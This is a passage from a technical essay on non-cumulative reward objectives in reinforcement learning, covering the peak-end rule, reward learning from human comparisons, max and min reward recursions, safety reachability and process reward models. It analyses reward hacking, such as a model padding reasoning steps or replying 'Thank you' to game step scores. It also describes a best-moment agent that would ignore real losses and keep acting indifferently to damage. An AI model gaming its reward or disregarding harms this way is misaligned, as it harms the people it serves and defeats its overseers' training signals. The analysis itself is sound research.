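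No weighted sum fits both answers. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights on the two months, and let $F$ and $G$ be the values of the dinners, with $F$ larger. Wanting the French dinner early implies $w_1 > w_2$. Wanting it second implies

$$w_1 G + w_2 F > w_1 F + w_2 G,$$

which simplifies to $w_2 > w_1$. Only 20% had chosen to delay the French dinner on its own, so at least 37% of the group must have given the inconsistent pair of answers.

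The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced the Greek dinner with dinner at home. Most people eat at home on most nights anyway, so mentioning this hardly changes the options, but it does remind people that they are choosing a sequence.

Loewenstein and Prelec also asked 48 museum visitors to schedule one weekend with an irritating aunt and one with friends. If the weekends were consecutive, 90% put the aunt first. If they were six months apart, only 52% did. The researchers argue that no set of weights fits this pattern, but a majority put the aunt first in each case. Even for those who switched, the researchers must assume that they would put the aunt first in any pair of consecutive weekends.

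A preference for improvement also depends on how researchers ask about it. In one study, 83% of respondents preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell by the same amount. Frederick and Loewenstein (2008) point out in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences* that choosing between ready-made sequences draws attention to the trend. They instead asked 100 people waiting for jury duty to spread 30 films, 30 massages and 30 severe headaches over eight years. About 47% of the resulting sequences were flat, 27% got worse and 26% got better. Asking people to put a price on sequences didn't reveal a preference for improvement either.

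Spreading treats evenly is compatible with adding up rewards, because a fifth massage in one year may be worth less than the fourth. A preference for rising sequences may also be compatible with adding. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest that people may expect a rising salary to keep rising, or may enjoy looking forward to something good. Someone who includes the pleasure of anticipation in the total can save the best for last while still adding up rewards.

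### An argument for adding up experience

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin think that the peak-end pattern is a mistake, and they give axioms for what people should be estimating. They start from instant utility, which is how good or bad a moment feels, with zero for a neutral feeling. An episode's total utility then has to meet three conditions:

- Adding a stretch of neutral feeling changes nothing.
- Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
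- Replacing one part of an episode with a part of higher total utility raises the total for the whole episode.

With a continuity assumption, they prove that total utility must rank episodes by

$$\int_0^T v(u(t))\,dt,$$

where $T$ is the length of the episode, $u(t)$ is instant utility at time $t$, and $v$ is a function that never decreases and gives 0 for a neutral feeling. A further axiom about equal increases in instant utility makes $v$ unnecessary, so the total is the plain integral of $u$.

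The proof resembles Debreu's. It divides the episode into equal intervals. The third axiom makes preferences separable across these intervals, so a sum of functions, one for each interval, can represent the preferences. An episode that starts with a pleasant interval and is otherwise neutral is as good as one that ends with the same pleasant interval, because both consist of one pleasant interval plus neutral time. Every interval must therefore have the same function, which rules out discounting. Kahneman and colleagues think this is appropriate because an episode's total utility, unlike a decision, does not belong to any particular date.

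Calling the cold-water choice a mistake requires only the first two axioms, not the whole theorem. Adding 30 neutral seconds to the short trial changes nothing, and making those seconds painful can't improve matters. Someone who judges painful episodes by their worst moment can accept both axioms without summing pain over time. The peak-end rule and the average both violate the axiom about neutral time. Under the peak-end rule, half a minute of feeling nothing after pain of 8.5 would cut the score to about 4.3.

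Ruling out every preference for improvement also requires the third axiom, which is the one Velleman would reject. Kahneman and colleagues defend it only for feelings. A strenuous walk may be more appealing after a morning at a computer than after a morning of tennis, but they expect the walk's instant utility to reflect this. They also limit the theory to cases where a separate value judgement makes experience the relevant standard. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, argues that even with these limits, separability and indifference to timing face philosophical problems.

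### Mistake or preference?

If people choose a longer painful episode because they value a gentle ending, they should still choose it when they can see exactly what it involves. But Kahneman and colleagues report that people who compare hypothetical versions of the two cold-water trials side by side almost always pick the short one. The students also tended to say that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, even though it contained all the pain of the short trial and more. One muttered that the choice "doesn't seem to make much sense".

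A person could knowingly accept more pain for a better memory, but Kahneman and colleagues found no sign that their students had this in mind. The memory may matter more in medicine, because if a gentler ending makes a patient less afraid of the next screening, a sum over many years could favour the longer procedure. In *More pain or less?*, Broome (1996) examines the moral problem this creates for doctors, who would be causing more pain so that patients judge it less bad. Asking for consent doesn't settle the matter, because Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain for a better memory, but that patients who had been through both versions would generally choose to repeat the longer one.

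The preference for improving sequences is easier to defend in one respect. People express it when they can see both complete sequences, so it needn't involve a false belief about the total. But a preference that disappears when the question changes may not be settled. A better test would show people their conflicting answers and ask which they want to keep.

### Learning rewards from comparisons

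Engineers face a version of this problem when they train an AI system on human judgements. A person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one, and the system looks for rewards that would explain many such choices. To do that, it needs an assumption about how people judge a clip. The usual assumption, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, is that people compare sums. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the summed rewards of the clips, the probability of choosing A is

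$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_A - G_B)}}.$$

Equal sums give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, call this sum the partial return, because it stops where the clip stops. Their counterexample is a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and receives a reward of −1 per step. Clip A shows one step to the left, and clip B shows two steps that bring the robot closer to the treasure. The partial returns are −1 and −2, so the usual model predicts a preference for A. But a person who thinks the left side is a dead end will choose B, because they also consider what happens after the clip.

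There are two main ways to include the future. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one available. Marklund and Van Roy use the same quantity with the sign reversed and call it cumulative advantage. They themselves favour the bootstrapped return, which adds the person's estimate $V$ of the rewards still to come after the clip ends. For a clip with $n$ rewards that ends in state $s$, it is

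$$r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_n + V(s).$$

The difference matters when people have false beliefs. Suppose someone chooses clip A because they wrongly think the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, next to the treasure. A system that models choices using cumulative advantage and the grid's true dynamics can fit this choice only by inferring a large reward on the left. A system that uses the bootstrapped return instead can represent the false belief in $V$ and still learn the correct rewards.

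Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works whenever the person's preferences over endless histories come from summed rewards and the person judges each clip by imagining one consistent way for the future to continue. They also simulated two people with the same goal but different beliefs about whether a five-by-five grid wraps around. The system recovered the shared rewards from either person's choices, although it needed about 15,000 comparisons for reasonable accuracy. It learned faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the two values of $V$ then cancel.

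The next table shows whether each assumption leads to rewards that match the person's goals, given unlimited data. In the middle row, the system has an accurate model of how the environment works.

| What the person goes by | System assumes partial return | System assumes cumulative advantage | System assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct |
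| Bootstrapped return | Not in general | Not in general | Yes |

The bottom-left cell describes the usual method applied to people who think ahead. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can fail. Suppose two clips each show one move from the same starting state. The starting reward cancels, so the person's choice depends only on the difference in $V$ between the states the clips end in. A system that assumes the person sums rewards interprets that difference as a difference in reward. With enough data, the rewards it learns equal $V$ plus a constant, so it treats a useful step towards a goal as the goal itself.

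Their example has three states. An agent usually waits a long time in a common state with a reward of 0. It then reaches a stepping stone with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to the common state. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and the agent has a 1% chance per step of leaving the common state. The best policy averages a reward of about 0.97 per step. Relative to the common state, $V$ is about 97 at the stepping stone and 99 at the goal. If the agent treats these numbers as rewards, it can get 97 per step by staying on the stepping stone but only about 1.9 by continuing to the goal. It therefore stays and gets a true reward of −1 at every step, which is the worst possible average.

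A much smaller error has the same effect. If the system learns every reward correctly except the stepping stone's, which it sets at 5, staying there earns 5 per step and moving on earns about 1. The example depends on the agent being able to stay at the stepping stone indefinitely but not revisit the goal often, so such errors may do less harm in other environments.

All three models assume that the person ultimately cares about a sum. A person who follows the peak-end rule would mislead a system that assumes partial return. If they prefer the discomfort series 2, 5, 8, 4 to 2, 5, 8, the first three terms cancel, and the system must conclude that discomfort of 4 has a positive reward. It might then prolong moderate pain on purpose. The bootstrapped return can avoid this conclusion if the state includes the current level of discomfort, because $V$ can then be higher after a mild ending than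 after a harsh one. But $V$ depends only on the final state, so it can't represent the extra weight the person gives to the worst moment earlier in the clip.

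## What if only the best moment counts?

The peak-end rule gives half the weight to the most intense moment of an episode. The maximum-reward objective gives all the weight to the best one. Without a discount, the maximum-reward return of a history is

$$\hat G = \max(r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_T),$$

and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected $\hat G$.

Counting only the best moment is an unappealing way to judge a life, but it makes sense for a search. Suppose a chemist changes a molecule one reaction at a time, and a computer scores each product as a possible drug. A run that scores 6, 6, 6 has a higher total than one that scores 1, 9, 2, but the chemist would prefer the second, because she can keep the molecule that scored 9 and discard the others. Rewarding only the final molecule doesn't work either, because the best one may turn up halfway. *Maximum Reward Formulation in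 Reinforcement Learning* (Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues, 2020) gives several other examples, such as finding the formula that best fits some data, or a robot's most likely position on a map.

### Crossing a grid for a single 9

K. H. Quah and Chai Quek published the first learning rule for this objective in 2006 and tried it on a problem of when to stop. Gottipati and colleagues developed theirs from Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. After each step, Q-learning moves the estimate a little way towards

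$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The new rule puts a maximum where the plus sign was:

$$\max\!\big(r,\; \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big).$$

They compared the two on a grid with 3 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has 11 moves. Some squares contain gold, which the agent can collect once, and empty squares give a reward of −1. The bottom row has a steady supply of gold worth between 2.1 and 2.9 a square, with gold worth 6 at the end. The top row is poorer for most of its length but has gold worth 7.2 and then 9. Almost every square in the middle row gives a reward of −8.

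| Route | Total reward | Largest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right along the bottom row | 27.5 | 6 |
| Up to the top row, then right | 26.8 | 9 |
| Up to the middle row, right, then up to the 9 | −64 | 9 |

In all ten runs, Q-learning settled on the bottom row and the maximum rule settled on the top row, where the total reward is 0.7 lower but includes a single 9. The maximum rule ranks the table's last route, which the trained agents didn't take, equal to the top row. Both routes reach the 9 on the eleventh move, so even a discount can't separate them. Early in training, the agent did cross the middle row to get to the 9.

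Gottipati and colleagues then added the rule to an existing system that designs molecules through a series of simulated chemical reactions. The best predicted scores against three HIV targets rose from 7.89 to 7.97, from 7.55 to 7.67 and from 9.05 to 9.20. These gains are small, and they come from a model's predictions of each molecule's activity, not laboratory tests. Every method, including random search, scored 0.948 on a measure of general drug-likeness. The results were also sensitive to the discount factor, and the best value differed from one score to another.

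### Why "max" can't simply replace "plus"

The problem with the new rule doesn't show up in the grid because the grid involves no chance. Gottipati and colleagues replace the average of a maximum with the maximum of an average at one step of their derivation. These can differ when outcomes are random, whereas the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages.

*To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) gives an example that illustrates the problem. An agent first receives a guaranteed reward of 6. It then chooses between two even-chance gambles, one paying 12 or 0 and the other paying 9 or 7, and the run ends. Rewards are not discounted.

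If the agent takes the first gamble, its best reward will be 12 or 6, since it keeps the 6 when the gamble pays nothing. The expected maximum is 9. If it takes the second gamble, its best reward will be 9 or 7, which averages 8. So it should take the first.

The simple recursion works backwards, averaging each gamble before comparing it with the 6 the agent already has. The first gamble averages 6 and the second averages 8, so the recursion values the two plans at max(6, 6) = 6 and max(6, 8) = 8. It ranks the second gamble higher because it counts a payout of 0 as 0, even though the agent's best reward would still be 6.

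Gottipati and colleagues proved that repeated updating with their rule converges. But when chance is involved, the values it converges to can be lower than the true expected maximum. They are never higher, because the maximum of an average can't exceed the average of the maximum. Wei Cui and Wei Yu pointed out in 2023 that methods of this type are guaranteed to find the best policy only in deterministic environments.

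### Carrying the best reward along

The right choice between the two gambles depends on the best reward the agent has already received. If that reward is $y$, the expected maxima are as follows.

| Best reward so far ($y$) | Gamble on 12 or 0 | Gamble on 9 or 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 9 | 8 |
| 9 | 10.5 | 9 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 |

The agent should switch gambles when $y$ passes 4. A policy that looks only at the current state can't do this, so Veviurko and colleagues add $y$ to the state. Let $V(s,y)$ be the highest expected maximum for an agent in state $s$ whose best reward so far is $y$. Without a discount,

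$$V(s,y) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(s', \max(y,r))\big],$$

and $V = y$ when the run ends. In the example, the agent starts with $y = 0$, and the first reward raises it to 6. The two gambles are then worth 9 and 8, as they should be. The average is now taken over final maxima, so nothing has to pass through anything.

With a discount, the agent divides $y$ by γ at every step, so that it can compare an old reward directly with a new one:

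$$V(s,y) = \gamma \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(s', y')\big], \qquad y' = \frac{\max(y,r)}{\gamma}.$$

Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent receives a reward of 6. Fifty steps later, $y$ has grown to about 9.9, and a new reward must be larger than that to count. For tasks that never end, Veviurko and colleagues also replace $V(s',y')$ with $y'$ whenever $y'$ is larger, because otherwise a value of zero everywhere would satisfy the equation. They prove that each update shrinks errors by a factor of γ, even when chance is involved.

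They tested the idea on tasks where the agent has to reach a goal and the other rewards only help guide it there. In one, it steers a ball through a maze. Squares nearer the goal bring larger rewards, but in some versions only every second, third or fourth square brings any. Two standard learning algorithms, PPO and TD3, worked at every spacing when they used the maximum. The usual versions, which sum rewards, often learned poor policies when the rewarded squares were far apart. In a version of the maze where random actions replaced some of the agent's own, the repaired method still learned to reach the goal, but the simple recursion gave highly inconsistent results.

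They also trained a simulated robot arm to push or slide a puck to a target. TD3 failed completely at both tasks when it used summed rewards, but learned to reach the target in both when it used the maximum reward.

Veviurko and colleagues suggest two reasons for these results. The first is that when an agent sums, the target for each estimate is the reward plus another estimate, which keeps changing during training. When an agent goes by the maximum and has just received the largest reward available, the target is that reward, which doesn't change. The second is that an agent that sums can do quite well by staying on a square with a moderate reward and collecting it repeatedly, while an agent that goes by the maximum gets nothing more from staying, so it loses nothing by exploring. The measure of success probably also favoured going by the maximum, since it counted a run as successful if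 the agent reached the goal at any point.

Hints can't change the optimal policy if the goal has the highest reward and there is no discount. But with γ = 0.99, an agent that has just received a reward of 0.9 gains nothing from a goal worth 1 unless it reaches the goal within ten steps.

Once $y$ is part of the state, the maximum can be turned back into a sum. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, pay the agent only for beating its record:

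$$\text{new reward} = \max(0,\; r - y).$$

This is the trick from Bowling and colleagues again, and it lets engineers use any standard algorithm without changing its code.

The main application is to problems where an agent keeps modifying something to reduce a quantity, such as the number of parts in a circuit. Suppose a circuit starts with 10 parts, grows to 12, shrinks to 7 and ends at 9. If each reward is the number of parts removed, the rewards are −2, 5 and −2, which sum to 1. But the engineer can use the 7-part version, which has 3 fewer parts than the original. So Nägele and colleagues maximise the highest running total, which here is 3, not the largest single reward, which is 5. The agent then doesn't have to learn when to stop, and it isn't penalised for making a circuit temporarily worse on the way to a better one.

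When simplifying diagrams of quantum computations, an agent that maximized its largest single reward needed about half as many training steps as one that summed its rewards to reach the same performance. Using the maximum made no clear difference in a search for quantum error-correcting codes. In the related task of finding programs that prepare encoded quantum states, it raised average performance during training by 3% to 62%, depending on the size of the problem. Learning was slow at first when runs lasted many hundreds of steps, perhaps because an untrained agent mostly makes things worse and so gets no reward for almost the whole run.

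### The best of many attempts

So far, the maximum has been over the steps of one run. Language models are often used with best-of-N sampling, which takes the maximum over separate attempts instead. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

A designer can score each attempt by its largest reward or train for the best of several attempts, and neither choice requires the other. If two attempts earn rewards (1, 3, 5) and (0, 6), the first is better by its sum and the second by its largest reward. An agent can therefore sum its rewards over time and still be trained for the best of several attempts. In practice, a rejected attempt is usually just a discarded draft, whereas every step of a run has actually happened.

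Standard training raises the average score of a single response, but best-of-N sampling depends on the highest scores a model can reach. If one model's scores follow a bell curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and another's follow one with mean 4 and standard deviation 2, the first gives better single responses on average. But with ten attempts, the expected best score is about 6.5 for the first model and 7.1 for the second, and with a hundred it is about 7.5 and 9.0.

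Training directly for the best of 128 responses would normally require generating at least 128 for every training prompt. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, use only 64. They assume that the upper part of the distribution is shaped like a bell curve, measure the mean and spread of the top quarter of the 64 responses, and extrapolate to the best of 128.

They trained a small Llama model to follow instructions and tested it on 250 new prompts. The table compares their method with GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, and with a version of GRPO that normalises the rewards.

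| Training method | Average score, one response | Average score, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1.13 | 12.15 |
| Normalised GRPO | 0.45 | 13.12 |
| Tail extrapolation | 0.58 | 13.72 |

The new method already has much of its lead over plain GRPO with a single response, so attention to the best attempts can't explain all of that lead. The comparison with normalised GRPO is more informative. There the lead grows from 0.13 to 0.59, as one would expect from a method aimed at the top of the distribution. Another language model compared the best-of-128 answers and preferred the new method's answer to normalised GRPO's on 136 of the 250 prompts, a margin small enough to be due to chance.

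### Searching for a record

Scientific discovery is an extreme case, because one excellent solution is worth more than any number of decent ones. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a language model on a single open problem as the model tries to solve it. The model writes a program, a checker scores the result, and training updates the model's weights. A typical run has 50 rounds of 512 attempts and costs about \$500.

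Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that average reward is the wrong target here. If the fastest known program takes 2,000 microseconds, getting to 1,900 might require a breakthrough, but the two programs would receive almost the same reward. A model trained on the average may therefore stick to safe solutions. Apart from a scale factor, their objective is the risk-seeking version of the exponential utility from the discussion of risk, with a positive coefficient β in place of λ. As β grows, this utility approaches the highest reward the model has any chance of getting. Suppose one policy always scores 5, and another scores 10 in one attempt out of a hundred and 0 otherwise. The second averages 0.1, but its exponential utility is 5.4 when β = 1 and 9.5 when β = 10, while the first policy's is 5 for any β. The researchers found that a large β makes early training unstable and a small one gives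 too weak a signal later, so they adjust β during training.

The method, which they call TTT-Discover, set several records with an open model, gpt-oss-120b.

| Problem | Better is | Previous best | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50314 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9610 | 0.9591 |
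| Graphics-chip program on an H100 (microseconds) | Lower | 1,371 | 1,161 |
| The same on an A100 (microseconds) | Lower | 4,532 | 2,198 |

The goal in the Erdős problem is to split the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two equal groups so that the most common difference between a number in one group and a number in the other occurs as few times as possible. The previous record belonged to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites promising programs. The new method's solutions would also have come first in two past programming contests.

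It's less clear how much of this is due to the objective. TTT-Discover usually starts an attempt from a good earlier solution, so a chain of separate attempts becomes something like one long run. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried the H100 task with and without this feature, and report the fastest program from each run:

| Training objective | Starting from earlier solutions | Starting from scratch |
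|---|---|---|
| Exponential, with β adjusted | 1,203 | 5,274 |
| Average reward | 1,986 | 5,329 |
| No training | 2,061 | 5,352 |

Reusing earlier solutions made by far the larger difference. The exponential objective cut the runtime by 39% when the model could reuse them, but by only 1% when it couldn't.

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) also reuses earlier solutions, but without training the model. Its method prompts a language model for many edits to the best program found so far, tests them all, and replaces the program whenever an edit scores at least as well. The search needs to store only the best program and its score, much as Veviurko's agent needs to store only $y$.

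Hill Sampling set a record among published methods for packing 26 circles into a square. It took under five hours and beat the previous record only in the ninth digit. On the Erdős problem, it reached 0.380898 with a 24-billion-parameter model, which beats AlphaEvolve but not TTT-Discover, which uses a much larger model. On a third problem, about sums and differences of sets, it reached only 96% of AlphaEvolve's score.

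Beck and colleagues also tried updating the model's weights by making random changes to them and moving toward the ones that scored well. On the circles, this improved the average program but made the best one worse. Scoring each change by the best of eight attempts didn't solve the problem, and neither did adding the updates to Hill Sampling.

This is a warning against judging a search by its average, but it doesn't show that training is useless for discovery. Beck and colleagues used smaller models than TTT-Discover and updated the weights differently. They also didn't test the H100 task, where training helped most visibly.

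### How an agent that wants one good moment behaves

In all these searches, a bad attempt wastes little more than computer time. An agent that acts in the world and judges only by its best reward would ignore real losses in the same way. It would be indifferent between crossing the grid for a total of −64 and for 26.8, provided it got the 9 both times. A loss matters to it only if it reduces the chance of a higher best reward. For example, it would avoid wrecking itself before it reached the 9, but might not afterwards if nothing better was available.

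It also has a taste for gambles. Suppose its best reward so far is 6 and it can choose one of three options, each of which pays 6 on average:

- A certain 6 leaves its maximum at 6.
- An even chance of 12 or 0 gives an expected maximum of 9.
- A 1% chance of 600, and otherwise 0, gives an expected maximum of 11.94.

The reward it already has protects it from the bad outcomes, so it prefers the widest spread. Future opportunities have the same effect. Two tosses for 12 or 0 have an expected maximum of 9, while two certain 6s have a maximum of 6. But if the agent has received nothing and has only one gamble left, it chooses by the average payoff, as the top row of the table of gambles shows. A model trained with the exponential objective would seek risk even then.

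If rewards can't exceed 10 and the agent is certain it has already received a 10, nothing it does can raise its maximum, so it has no further motive to act. An agent that sums its rewards would keep collecting 10s.

An agent that is unsure whether it received the 10 always has some reason to try again. Suppose it is only 90% sure, perhaps because its sensor is unreliable, and that otherwise its best reward is 0. Its expected maximum is 9. One more attempt with an even chance of success raises this to 9.5, and another raises it to 9.75. To have no reason to continue, the agent must also know that 10 is the highest possible reward. Mathematicians have proved that the answer to the Erdős problem is above 0.379005, but nobody knows how close to that number a solution can get. A program searching for the lowest value could therefore never be sure it had finished.

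Even an agent that is certain it has received the maximum reward of 10 may keep acting. All its options are now equally good, so it has no reason to resist being switched off or to sit still. It may carry on with whatever habits it learned in training, and any damage it does from then on won't lower its score.

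## What if the worst moment decides?

An agent that judges a history by its best reward ignores its losses. An agent that judges by its worst reward ignores everything else. Its minimum-reward return is

$$\min(r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_T),$$

and it looks for the policy with the highest expected value of this number. The rule suits anything that fails at its weakest point. Data crosses a network no faster than the narrowest link on its route allows. A robot that clears ten obstacles by a metre and hits the eleventh has still crashed, and a proof with one invalid step proves nothing.

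### The widest route through a network

Cui and Yu (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Cumulative Objective*, put a minimum where Q-learning has a plus sign, so that each estimate moves towards

$$\min\!\big(r,\; \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big).$$

One of their tests uses a small network with a source s, a destination t and four relay points. The capacities of its ten one-way links are:

| From | To |
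|---|---|
| s | a (4), b (6) |
| a | c (8), d (5) |
| b | a (7), c (9), d (3) |
| c | d (4), t (3) |
| d | t (5) |

With γ = 1, the agent can work backwards. The only link from d carries 5. From c, the route through d carries 4, the smaller of 4 and 5, which beats the direct link's 3. From a, the route through d carries 5 and the route through c only 4. From b, the best choice is a, which allows 5. From the source, going to b first allows 5 and going to a first allows 4. The best route is therefore s–b–a–d–t, with a capacity of 5. An agent that sums the capacities prefers s–b–a–c–d–t, because its capacities total 30, against 23 for the best route, but it carries only 4.

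Cui and Yu also prove when such a substitution works. Let $g(r,v)$ be any operation that combines the next reward $r$ with the value $v$ of what follows. If γ is below 1 and

$$|g(r,v) - g(r,w)| \le |v - w|$$

for all numbers, repeated updating converges to a single set of values. If raising $v$ also never lowers $g(r,v)$, and the environment is deterministic, those values give the best policy. The sum, the maximum and the minimum meet both conditions. A product can fail the first, since with $r = 3$, raising $v$ from 1 to 2 raises the product by 3.

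The effect of discounting on a minimum depends on the sign of the rewards. If they are positive, discounting makes distant links look narrower than they are, which is why Cui and Yu set γ = 1 for routing. If they are negative, it makes a late disaster count for less than an early one, so the agent tries to postpone it. Cui and Yu use this in CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. Their agent gets −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise, and it learns about as quickly as an ordinary agent that gets +1 for every step. But this hardly tests the minimum, because the run ends when the pole falls, so only one reward isn't zero and the discounted minimum equals the discounted sum.

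A harder experiment simulates a wireless network in which three streams of data cross a square kilometre, passing from device to device, and nearby transmissions interfere with each other. Cui and Yu trained three kinds of agent and tested them on 1,000 new layouts.

| What the agent learns from | Links per route | Average capacity (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, updated link by link | 13.0 | 1.76 |
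| Minimum, measured once the route is complete | 13.8 | 1.42 |
| Sum | 31.2 | 0.21 |

The agent that sums builds long chains of short links because every link adds to its total, but the extra links interfere with one another. No engineer would choose a route by adding up the capacities of its links, so the last row mainly shows the effect of using the wrong rule. The first two rows are a fairer test of the new update because both agents have the same objective.

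### Which states are safe?

Control engineers have long used the worst value over time to decide whether a system is safe, in a method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. They give each state a margin $g(s)$, which is negative exactly when the system has failed. For a car that must not cross a line, the margin could be its distance from the line. The value of a state is the largest minimum margin that the agent can secure from there onwards, and without chance it satisfies

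$$V(s) = \min\!\big\{g(s),\; \max_a V(s')\big\}.$$

The safe set contains every state with $V(s) \ge 0$.

Suppose the car is 9 metres from the line and moving at 5 metres per step, and braking lowers its speed by 1 before each move. Even if it brakes at once, its margins will be 9, 5, 2, 0 and −1. The value of its state is the lowest of these, −1, although its current margin looks comfortable. From 12 metres away at the same speed, it would stop with 2 metres to spare, so that state is safe.

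Ganai, Gao and Herbert explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that engineers traditionally computed these values on a grid, which is practical for at most about six variables. In *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues introduced a way to learn the values instead and tested it on simulated robots with up to 18 variables.

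Like the undiscounted maximum, this recursion can have many solutions, so Fisac and colleagues add a discount:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\!\big\{g(s),\; \max_a V(s')\big\}.$$

This equation has only one solution, and repeated updating converges to it. One can think of $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the run ends now, in which case only the current margin matters.

However, the discount can change which states count as safe. With γ = 0.9, a car 9 metres from the line has a value of about 0.86, so the method classes it as safe even though it will certainly cross. With γ = 0.99, its value is −0.80, which correctly marks it as unsafe. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by multiplying each margin by a factor that shrinks with delay. Shrinking a negative margin leaves it negative,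 so a future failure still makes the value negative. For the same car and γ = 0.9, the smallest discounted margin is about −0.66. In an endless run, though, the discount shrinks even a wide margin towards 0, so every safe state has a value of 0, which shows that the car is safe but not how much room it has.

Engineers often assume that wind or another driver will do the worst thing possible. The agent then takes a minimum over disturbances as well as a minimum over time. The order of the two doesn't matter, so the simple recursion remains exact, whereas averaging over chance outcomes would break it. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses this worst-case version. Planning for the worst can make an agent very cautious, though, and Ganai and colleagues describe an alternative that works with ordinary probabilities. The agent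 records only whether it has failed, as 1 or 0, and $\phi(s)$ is the lowest achievable probability of ever failing:

$$\phi(s) = \max\!\big\{\text{failed}(s),\; \min_a \mathbb{E}[\phi(s')]\big\}.$$

If the agent has failed, the result is 1 whatever comes next. If it hasn't, the result is the average, and taking the maximum doesn't distort it. This restates the all-success rule from earlier.

If a car's only goal is to keep its smallest safety margin as large as possible, it has no reason to drive anywhere. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, therefore combine the safety value with an ordinary sum of task rewards. Roughly, an action's value is the smaller of the two, so the agent works on its task when the task total is smaller and on safety when the safety value is smaller. To compare them, someone has to choose how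 to convert metres of clearance into units of reward. In simulated control tasks with an adversary disturbing the agent, the method rarely broke the safety limits.

### Scoring an argument by its weakest step

A process reward model is a language model that scores each step of another model's reasoning. Engineers often use one to pick the best of several answers, usually ranking each answer by its lowest-scoring step. But when they used the same scores for training, they added them up. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues argue in *Stop Summation* (2025) that this mismatch explains why such training so often fails.

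When step scores are summed, a model can raise the total by padding its answer with steps that score above zero. Suppose an answer has two planning steps that score 0.8 each and a wrong calculation that scores −0.5. Two more planning steps would raise the sum from 1.1 to 2.7, but the minimum would stay at −0.5. Cheng and colleagues examine a real answer with three planning steps followed by six steps of a flawed solution. Training on the sum made the planning steps more likely and the wrong steps less likely, so the model learned to discuss problems without solving them. Training on the minimum made all nine steps less likely, with the largest drop at the first mistake.

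They make this change by reweighting the scores:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i.$$

With $T = 0.1$, the value they use, the scores (0.8, 0.8, −0.5) become almost exactly (0, 0, −0.5). Standard software can then add them, and the total is close to the minimum. As with other sums that imitate a different rule, each new reward depends on the rest of the answer.

The table gives the average accuracy of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks. All rows except the first two report the best version saved during training.

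| Training signal | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5 |
| Sum of step scores, after 80 rounds | about 30 |
| Minimum step score | 49.3 |
| Whether the final answer is correct | 48.3 |
| Minimum step score, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

Training on the sum collapsed after 25 rounds. Training on the minimum did about as well as checking final answers, in roughly 30% as many rounds. The last method's lead over answer-checking is less solid than it looks, because 4.5 of the 5 points come from a single benchmark, AMC23.

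Using the minimum only delayed the gaming of the scores. After about 270 rounds, the model trained on step scores alone began to reply "Thank you" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues blame the scoring model, which scores each step without information about whether more will follow. But the minimum also gives the model no incentive to continue, since an extra step can lower the worst score but never raise it. Summing the scores instead encourages padding. Checking some of the final answers largely prevented the problem.

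### Remembering the worst so far

When chance is involved, the simple recursion overestimates the expected minimum, just as it underestimates the expected maximum. If an agent receives a reward of 5 and then has an even chance of 10 or 0, the recursion gives 5, but the expected minimum is 2.5. Overestimating the minimum is the more dangerous error for an agent meant to avoid disasters.

Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, use the same repair as Veviurko and colleagues. They work with costs, so the worst step is the one with the largest cost, and they add the largest cost so far, λ, to the state:

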